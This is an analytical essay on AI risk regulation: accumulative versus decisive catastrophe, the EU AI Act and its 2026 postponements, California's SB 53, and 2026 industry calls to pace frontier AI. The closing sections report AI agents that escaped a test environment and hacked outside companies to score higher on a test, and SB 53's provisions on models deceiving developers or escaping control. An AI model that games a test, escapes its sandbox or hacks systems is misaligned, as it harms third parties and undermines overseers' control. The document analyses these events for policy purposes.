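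Vredenburgh also questions the premise that humanity is safe once a single barrier holds. A technical plateau would rule out superintelligent systems, but ordinary ones could still spread through banks, armies and governments without proper safeguards, which is enough to create accumulative risk. If each of the four barriers has a 0.5 chance of holding, and there is still a 5 per cent chance of accumulative collapse when at least one holds, the total risk rises from 6.25 per cent to about 10.9 per cent (0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.05).

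Cappelen and colleagues answer that their model can already include this danger. If fairly weak AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, they were powerful enough to threaten humanity, so by definition there was no technical plateau. This answer keeps the formula but changes the numbers people should put into it. Someone who gave a technical plateau a 0.5 chance because progress might stall now also has to consider whether the stalled systems would be harmless. If that lowers their estimate to 0.3, the risk becomes 0.7 × 0.5³, or 8.75 per cent.

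Another critic, the philosopher Leonard Dung, thinks the model gives only an upper bound on the risk, because it may leave out ways to survive. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle. But if people estimate the barriers without considering accumulative risk, they also leave out ways to perish, so the result is not an upper bound.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a ban would most plausibly come about after a serious AI accident turns public opinion. Vredenburgh argues that for some accumulative risks, the accident may come too late. Before the financial crisis, deregulation let banks hold less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small failures therefore did not lead to stricter rules, and reserves fell until the whole system was fragile.

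Central banks run stress tests that simulate a sudden shock and check whether banks could still meet their obligations. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for other social systems that depend on AI. A government might simulate losing its benefits software for a month and count how many people would still receive their money. In the toy case, such tests could help distinguish the strong society from the weakened one before a real shock hits.

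### When each decision is safe and the total is not

Politicians need not wait for an accident to impose a ban if they apply the precautionary principle in time. Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would require, or even permit, such an early ban, because that depends on how many decisions politicians consider together. She draws on Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022), which concerns risks that become serious only through a series of choices.

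Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Companies propose 100 new uses of AI, each with real benefits and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Each use is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, so the 100 together exceed the limit. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the uses singly or together. The problem also affects decisive risk, since each slightly more powerful model may add only a little to the chance of disaster.

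Vredenburgh concludes that culture and politics will settle the matter. She is pessimistic that governments will look at the whole series of decisions and ban powerful AI, because their thinking about climate change has been short-term.

Cappelen and colleagues share her doubts about the politics, and add that a European ban would do little if the United States and China kept developing AI. But they think an ideal regulator would eventually impose a ban. Developing AI this year makes society more dependent on it, which makes further development next year more likely, so a careful regulator counts those later risks too. And if the risk keeps rising, it must pass the limit at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

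That is a good answer to the charge that the principle can't condemn an accumulating risk, but a regulator still needs a way to track the total. Climate policy uses a carbon budget, which caps total emissions, so nobody has to prove that a particular power station is dangerous. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many essential services depend on the same model. But carbon dioxide is much easier to measure than lost resilience, and a cap on services would be only a rough substitute.

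### Injustice as a source of catastrophe

Vredenburgh and Kasirzadeh say little about why dangerous activities continue after people have noticed the damage. Natalie Jones argues in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023) that global injustice is part of the reason. Researchers on catastrophic risk have concentrated on "error and terror", meaning accidents and malicious acts by individuals or small groups. Jones wants them to examine economic and legal systems too, because unjust systems help produce catastrophic risk and obstruct the response to it.

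Her main example is climate change. Between 1990 and 2015 the richest tenth of the world's population caused 52 per cent of carbon emissions and the poorest half caused 7 per cent, yet poorer countries tend to be more vulnerable to the effects. She identifies three ways in which global rules make matters worse:

- Investment treaties let foreign companies challenge carbon taxes and emissions limits, and poorer countries can least afford to defend themselves.
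- By 2018 developing countries were spending on average more than a tenth of their revenue on debt repayments, which left less for climate measures.
- Patents have reduced imports of solar technology outside the richer countries.

Injustice has also delayed agreement. Many rich countries treated fairness as an obstacle to cutting emissions and did not offer poorer countries the money or technology to help. Poorer countries refused terms that would have held back their development, and Jones traces some thirty years of disagreement to this. On her account, fairness is partly a practical condition for reducing the risk.

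Precaution can increase inequality. Hydroelectric reservoirs have displaced communities that were already marginalised, and turning crops into ethanol fuel has raised food prices for poor people. Jones therefore favours precautionary measures that also reduce inequality, such as cancelling a country's debt in return for spending on climate protection, or waiving patents on renewable energy.

Jones leaves the link between AI and global justice to further research, and the comparison with climate change is uncertain. Poorer countries had some bargaining power over the climate because the world could not control emissions without them. Few countries can build frontier AI, so a small group could agree to limit it without asking anyone else. The reasons to treat the excluded countries fairly would then be more moral than practical. Their cooperation would matter more for accumulative risk, because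 every country that uses AI may have institutions to protect.

### The evidence for a path to collapse

Nobody has observed everyday AI harms build up to the collapse of a society. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need ways to identify dangerous thresholds, map how harms interact and calculate the combined risk. She proposes computer simulations as a next step, but these would be only as reliable as their assumptions about how people and institutions react.

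Parts of the path have some support. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reports the view that optimising for short-term efficiency can remove the diversity and spare capacity that help a system recover. One specialist in food and water security warned that over-reliance on any single farming technique reduces resilience. This is expert judgement about a mechanism, not a measurement of how far AI has weakened farming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a path from job losses to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Its flowchart helps show where a government could intervene, but gives no evidence of how often one step leads to the next.

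*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual harms from conversational AI attract less attention because they are harder to see and to attribute. It rightly notes that being less visible doesn't make a harm less significant. But a harm that is hard to see may also be small, so low visibility justifies monitoring for a harm but isn't evidence that it exists.

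*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, neglect how technology is embedded in society. This is a serious gap because how people respond may determine whether harms accumulate at all. The Dutch childcare scandal ruined families and brought down a government, but the state kept functioning and changed its repayment rules. Although one case can't show that harms never accumulate, this one shows that severe harm can lead to correction, even if too late for many victims.

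Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right, but partly because the evidence for the decisive route is also weak. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that work on catastrophic AI risk typically handles uncertainty through narrative and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. This makes the work hard to use for setting priorities. Comparing places that suffered similar shocks could provide better evidence on accumulation, by showing whether those with more damaged institutions beforehand recovered more slowly.

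### Victims who threaten nobody else

Even if harms do accumulate, how much a harm contributes to collapse is a poor measure of how much its victims matter. Suppose one faulty system wrongly stops payments to 10,000 isolated and very poor people, while another delays card payments for 20 million. The first may ruin lives without weakening anything that other people depend on, while the second may damage confidence in banks more. A regulator who cared only about collapse would fix the card payments first, whereas one who followed justice-centred precaution would start with the 10,000. This conflict is likely to recur, because people with little money or influence can often suffer badly without disrupting society.

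Kasirzadeh accepts that some present harms could not lead to catastrophe, and she doesn't claim that harms matter only because they could. A regulator can count the harm to victims and also any damage to resilience. The 10,000 then have a claim to protection even if their suffering would never destabilise anything.

The survival-stories model creates a sharper conflict. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a later system destroys humanity. They infer that preventing accidents can have a hidden drawback, and propose "accident leveraging", using an accident or near-accident to win support for a ban. They add that supporters of this strategy may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to requiring a licence before release, because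 liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

They deny that this supports causing or allowing accidents, and they accept that preventing a particular accident may barely affect the chance of a ban. Vredenburgh considers a regulator who goes further and keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an accident. Such a regulator would use the victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. A regulator without that intention has to rely on luck, because the accident must be bad enough to prompt a ban but not so bad that it ends humanity. Near-accidents are a better basis for the strategy, since publicising them can warn people without anyone being hurt.

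The two priorities also compete whenever a safeguard serves only one of them. Testing whether a new model hides dangerous abilities does not help a family that officials have wrongly accused of fraud. Even if eight of a regulator's 20 inspectors can do work that serves both, such as stress tests, the regulator still has to divide the other 12 between the two priorities.

Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to the failure of superintelligent systems and to the ways in which social harms compound. Using her proposal to decide how to assign inspectors would be risky. Studying how harms compound does not repair them, so a regulator could divide its staff equally between the two subjects and still have nobody to reopen the family's case.

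## How the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law divide protection

The European Union and California have both had to decide how much of their AI law should protect people from present harm and how much should guard against catastrophe. The EU put both aims into one statute, the AI Act of 2024, while California has used separate laws. Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules where most governments had issued guidelines.

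The EU Act has two tracks. One bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others. The other regulates the most capable general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, whatever people use them for.

### Bans and high-risk uses in the EU

One of the Act's bans covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The Act's preamble (*Recital 29*) gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An app that steers people in debt towards ruinous loans might qualify, and a regulator could act before anyone was harmed. But the ban would not cover a model that wrongly flags parents for fraud, because the harm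 doesn't come from a change in the parents' behaviour.

Even where the ban applies, a breach may be hard to prove. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* questions whether the ban's wording is clear enough to enforce. García-Berrio (2024), in *Facing fundamental rights in the age of preventive ex ante AI*, objects that a neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques leaves the injured person to prove that they would have decided differently without the AI. Public authorities enforce the bans, so victims need not prove this alone, but an authority would have the same difficulty. The bans became enforceable in August 2025. About six months later, no authority had announced any action under them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

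The Act's "high-risk" category is more useful to people like the Dutch parents. The list of uses in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness, assessing asylum claims and deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. A listed system is normally high-risk because of its purpose, so nobody has to show that it has harmed anyone. *Recital 58* explains that benefit systems can affect people's livelihoods and their rights to non-discrimination and an effective remedy. Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent cannot get it from another provider, and a commentary from Oxford University Press (2024) notes that the Act ties vulnerability here to this dependence on public authorities.

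Having a human make the final decision doesn't exempt a system from the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of examples, classifies a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk even if an official decides the claim, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. This matters because the Dutch parents lost their right to an explanation when their claims went to a civil servant. The Commission's guidelines on classifying such systems were still a draft in mid-2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, so the examples may change.

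The list also has gaps that have little to do with how badly people get hurt. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a family whose bank freezes its account after a false fraud alert may not be covered, while one that loses its housing benefit for the same reason is. The Commission's examples put health insurance pricing on the list but suggest that software for handling claims may fall outside it, even though a refused claim can be worse for a sick person than a high premium.

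The company that supplies a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. This places the burden of proof on the provider, in line with the Wingspread Statement. But for most uses on the list, the provider does this assessment itself, so the protection depends partly on how honestly the provider looks for problems. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using most of these systems.

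Fry (2025) objects in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that laws of this kind treat deep uncertainty as if it were calculable risk, and that the choice of which risks to count reflects the interests of dominant groups. The objection about uncertainty has little force against the list, which includes hiring systems whatever their probability of harm. It has more force at the next step, when a provider must estimate how likely its system is to harm people. A provider that has never tested its software on disabled applicants may have no basis for an estimate, and a low number in its documents could wrongly reassure a regulator.

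### Models with systemic risk

The rules for models depend instead on "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk can be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a provider who disagrees has to argue that its model is an exception.

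Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The duties therefore begin without evidence that the model is dangerous. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rules also cover companies based outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market.

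The Commission published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When they look for other systemic risks, they must also consider a wider group that includes risks to fundamental rights, but they have to fully assess a risk from this group only if they conclude that it meets the Act's definition. A company can therefore avoid a full assessment of discrimination by deciding that it is not a systemic risk, an option it doesn't have for biological weapons.

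Ranking the risks this way is defensible because much discrimination depends on how an employer or a benefits office uses a model, which the high-risk rules cover. The developer may not know that anyone is using its model to sort job applications. But the argument works only if the high-risk rules are in force, and the EU postponed them in 2026.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. An explanation by the European Commission (2025) lists the original dates for the bans and the model duties. The Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

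| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, including exploitation of vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
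| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request a model provider's documents, evaluate the model and require changes (these powers are listed in the contents of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*). It can also fine providers, which it could not do during the first year that model providers' duties applied, according to Springflod's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. The corresponding protection for people whom high-risk systems are used to assess starts 16 months later.

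Some will wait longer, because the Act doesn't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes them. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that hiring software that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". But existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have only until August 2027.

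The original Act already exempted older systems, but the postponement enlarges that exemption. It also gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early, as the Green member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky told Soares. A precautionary rule should instead encourage companies to wait until they have tested a system.

### Competitiveness or fear of catastrophe

The EU can now enforce its rules on catastrophic risk from models, while protection for job applicants and benefit claimants is still more than a year away. The Omnibus kept the dates for the model rules and postponed the others. A supporter of the distraction argument could cite this timetable as evidence, but whether it supports the argument depends on why the Omnibus postponed those protections.

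When the European Commission proposed the change, it cited missing technical standards, delays in naming national authorities and the cost of complying without guidance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters, "This is not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the August 2026 deadline had been practically impossible to meet.

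The Omnibus also had a commercial aim. The Decoder reports that its stated goal was to make Europe more competitive while still protecting citizens, and that it reduced paperwork for firms with up to 750 employees. A Council of the EU text of the Omnibus refers to enabling innovation and avoiding overlapping supervision. TRT World reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules. Many industry groups also argued that makers of medical devices, toys and machinery should not have to follow both the Act and the safety laws for their products.

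Civil society groups thought these companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track lobbying, found that 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. They concluded that the reforms came from corporate "wish-lists". The figures show unequal access, which is a problem of procedural justice even if it didn't affect the outcome, but they don't show that the meetings caused the delay. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, was also disappointed, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

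These people disagree about whether the delay was wise, but the motives they discuss are lack of preparation and competitiveness, not a wish to concentrate on catastrophe. The changes fit that explanation. A legislature trying to free resources for catastrophic risk would have had little reason to add bans on sexual images or to insist that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the negotiators restored this registration duty.

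One piece of evidence supports displacement. The Commission finished the Code of Practice for models about three weeks before the model duties began, but it was still consulting on its high-risk guidelines in mid-2026. It may have put its best people on the model rules, and its staffing records could settle this. But more Commission staff would not have solved the whole problem, because member states appoint their own authorities and separate standards bodies write the technical standards. The model rules were also easier to prepare because they apply to far fewer organisations.

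The lack of standards justifies delaying some duties, but not necessarily all of them. A provider may need a technical standard to know how accurate its software should be, but a benefits office doesn't need one to tell claimants that software has scored them or to publish the indicators it uses. The EU could have started with those simpler duties in August 2026 and postponed the technical ones. This would have given claimants some protection at a modest cost to public offices and suppliers.

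### How California defines a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, deals only with the largest models. Its findings warn that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop it with "reasonable precaution". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a large loss. The loss must be one of these:

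- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

The loss must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
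- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Both conditions must be met, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the large loss and the three kinds of behaviour as alternatives, which makes the law look much wider than it is. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the single-incident condition to both the casualties and the damage.

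Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that acted alone to steal $150 million in each of ten unrelated incidents would not reach the threshold, even though the total would be $1.5 billion. If a chatbot's bad medical advice injured 5,000 people over a year, that would not count either, because bad advice is not one of the three kinds of behaviour the law covers. If a fraudster used a model to steal $2 billion but directed each step, the theft would not count because the law requires the absence of human oversight. The law also disregards falls in share value, harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and lawful activity by the federal government.

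SB 53's definition excludes discrimination, wrongful accusation and job losses, however many people they affect, along with nearly all of the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes. Migineishvili and colleagues cite Kaminski's argument that rules designed to anticipate risk may obscure the harms that are hardest to quantify and the risks to marginalised groups. SB 53 is a clear example, since a loss of trust in public services has no death toll or repair bill. Another law has to cover those harms, though leaving them out isn't necessarily a fault in a law with a narrow purpose.

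Any threshold for deaths or serious injuries would be somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft of California's law set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and legislators later lowered it to cover more events. But they weakened the bill in other ways, including by dropping a requirement for outside audits from 2030. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protection and made developers' assessments of models in internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis.

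California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and respond to catastrophic risk and what thresholds they use. They must follow the framework and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. But each company sets its own thresholds and doesn't have to convince the state that a model is safe. California therefore requires developers to investigate and disclose risk without fully reversing the burden of proof.

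Developers must report some smaller events too. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result, it must report this "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Even if nobody is hurt, it must also report a model that deceives it outside a test to get around the developer's controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. These reports could help the state learn from minor failures before a large one. But individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary, so outside researchers will find it hard to check whether the state is learning the right lessons.

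### A separate law for workers

In September 2026 California also banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. This law protects people whom SB 53 does not cover. It applies even if the decision affects only one worker and the software is far simpler than a frontier model.

The two measures suggest that a legislature can pursue both aims through separate laws. Newsom vetoed a stricter frontier-model bill in 2024 before signing SB 53, and he vetoed a broad bill on automated decisions about workers in 2025. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

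The two causes also share supporters. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union among the backers of SB 53, alongside groups worried about AI going rogue. A union that represents low-paid workers evidently didn't think a law on catastrophe would harm its members' other interests.

Separate laws help people facing present harm, who don't have to show that their injury might contribute to a disaster. The legislature can give each harm a suitable trigger and remedy. A worker should be able to object to a dismissal without showing that 50 people were dismissed in the same incident, and a law on biological weapons should not apply to every employer with scheduling software.

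The disadvantage is that the laws can leave some harms uncovered. The ban on AI-only firing doesn't protect people rejected by software for a job, a benefit or a flat. The EU's longer list covers hiring and public benefits, but only from December 2027. A ban on decisions made by AI alone may also do little if a manager can approve the software's recommendation without checking it, so what the manager has to check matters more than whether a manager is present. In the Netherlands, officials made the decisions and still ruined thousands of families.

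Separate laws can also draw on the same enforcers' limited time and staff. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the same office enforces state civil rights and consumer laws.

### Two invented systems

Suppose a contractor builds software that scores housing benefit claims for fraud. The software wrongly flags 1,000 families, whose payments stop for two months. Each family loses $1,200, and 50 families lose their homes. Suppose also a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a frontier model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and finds before release that the model can give expert-level help in making a dangerous virus. The table shows what the EU AI Act and SB 53 would do in each case.

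| System and law | Who is protected | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare software, EU Act | Benefit claimants | From December 2027 if new, by the end of 2030 if older | Complaint to a regulator, explanation of the decision, possible fines |
| Welfare software, SB 53 | Nobody | Never | None |
| Frontier model, EU Act | The public | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Commission can require changes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer |
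| Frontier model, SB 53 | The public and employees who report dangers | Since January 2026 | Disclosure, incident reports, penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

In Europe, the families' protection would depend heavily on when the software came into use. If the benefits office started using it on 1 November 2027, the supplier and the office could have until 2030 to comply, but if the office started on 1 January 2028, both would have to comply from the start. Until the Act applied, the families would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, as the Dutch parents did.

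Even afterwards, they would have to seek compensation under other law, though the Act would let them complain to a regulator and ask what part the software had played in the decision. A fine might have little effect on the office, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, and taxpayers would pay.

California's SB 53 would not apply to the software, because it is not a frontier model. The lost benefits also total only $1.2 million. Even if the contractor had built the software on a frontier model, the law would not help the families, because wrongly flagging claims does not involve a weapon, a crime committed without human supervision or a model escaping control. The families would have to appeal within the benefits system or bring a claim under other law.

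Both laws would apply to the frontier model. The EU Act would require the developer to reduce the danger, and the Commission could restrict the model or have it withdrawn if the developer did too little. The maximum fine for breaching the model duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so here it would be $60 million. SB 53 would require the developer to disclose a summary of its findings and follow its own framework. If the framework allowed the release, the state could not use SB 53 to stop it. A penalty of $1 million would be 0.05 per cent of the developer's revenue, so the developer would probably worry more about bad publicity.

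If the virus later killed people, neither law would compensate their relatives, who would have to sue under ordinary liability rules. The lack of compensation is easier to defend here than in the welfare case, because these duties are mainly meant to prevent deaths, and compensation is worth little in a disaster that kills the victims and bankrupts the company.

If the frontier developer also built the welfare software, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, might supervise both the model and the software. The Brussels Times reports that the Omnibus deal gave the office a supervisory role over some systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. The same officials might then have to choose between testing the model for dangerous abilities and checking why it had flagged 1,000 families. In early 2027, they would have enforceable rules for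 the model but not yet for how it scored the families.

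## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

The EU Act and California's SB 53 require developers to assess their largest models, but neither limits how fast those models may improve. In 2026, employees and executives of the leading AI companies began to ask for such limits after AI agents had broken into the systems of outside companies. These agents use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

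On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents broke in to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that society might need time to "harden" against what AI could now do.

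### From a letter to a delay

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), which leaves open who would decide when it was necessary. The blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

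In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI systems had started to speed up the building of their successors, and the July incident had shown what a large group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but argued that researchers could now use an extra year or two to study models that do misbehave.

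The Anthropic CEO's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

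Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. That suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes.

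On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The July incident evidently influenced the text, because one purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

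The accord is not enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company could face a much easier audit than another and both could pass. The accord does not call for a slowdown either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

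The companies did slow some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was a proactive step to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

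Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that only Anthropic knows the original starting date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. The company released new models in September and November, and its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. But the post argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay therefore probably happened, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it changed.

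### How a waiting period works

Amodei also wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail. Developers would assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government bodies or approved testers would examine models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Models that reached a given capability level would have to meet matching safety standards. Finally, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.

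The waiting period, the most novel of these ideas, aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. A single six-week delay moves every later model back by six weeks, whereas a waiting period adds time to each generation. If developers need the newest model to build the next one, the wait is added to every build, whether a build takes, say, 120 days now or only 30 days once AI does most of the work.

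| Time to build the next model | With no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |

The 90-day wait makes the slow cycle 1.75 times as long and the fast cycle four times as long. It therefore has the most effect in the situation Amodei fears, when AI is speeding up its own development. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

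Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. Research on safety and security is exempt, and at present Anthropic decides which research qualifies. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety work and also make the model more useful for building its successor.

OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how much smarter than people AI may become and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Like the computing thresholds in the EU and California, perplexity is easy to measure but only an indirect sign of danger, since a model can predict text very well whether or not it stays within the limits of its task.

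### What the July incident is evidence for

The July incident provides some of the real-world evidence on loss of control that Uuk and colleagues found lacking, because the agents reached real companies that nobody had told them to attack. The incident is enough to justify better isolation of test systems, duties to report such failures and outside checks on developers. A regulator can require all three without taking a view on extinction risk.

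The incident does not establish a probability of extinction. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, in a post quoted in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. Someone who already believed that could reasonably become more worried after July, but how much more depends on her starting estimate and on how much more likely she thinks such an incident is in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in one that is not. If she thinks it is three times as likely, a starting estimate of 1 per cent should rise to about 3 per cent, and one of 10 per cent should rise to 25 per cent. She cannot determine from the incident which starting estimate was right, or whether "three times" was.

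Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have long criticised apocalyptic claims about the environment, give a reason to choose a number lower than three. They say that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. If almost any capable agent would break out under those conditions, the incident is better evidence of how OpenAI ran its test than of where AI is heading.

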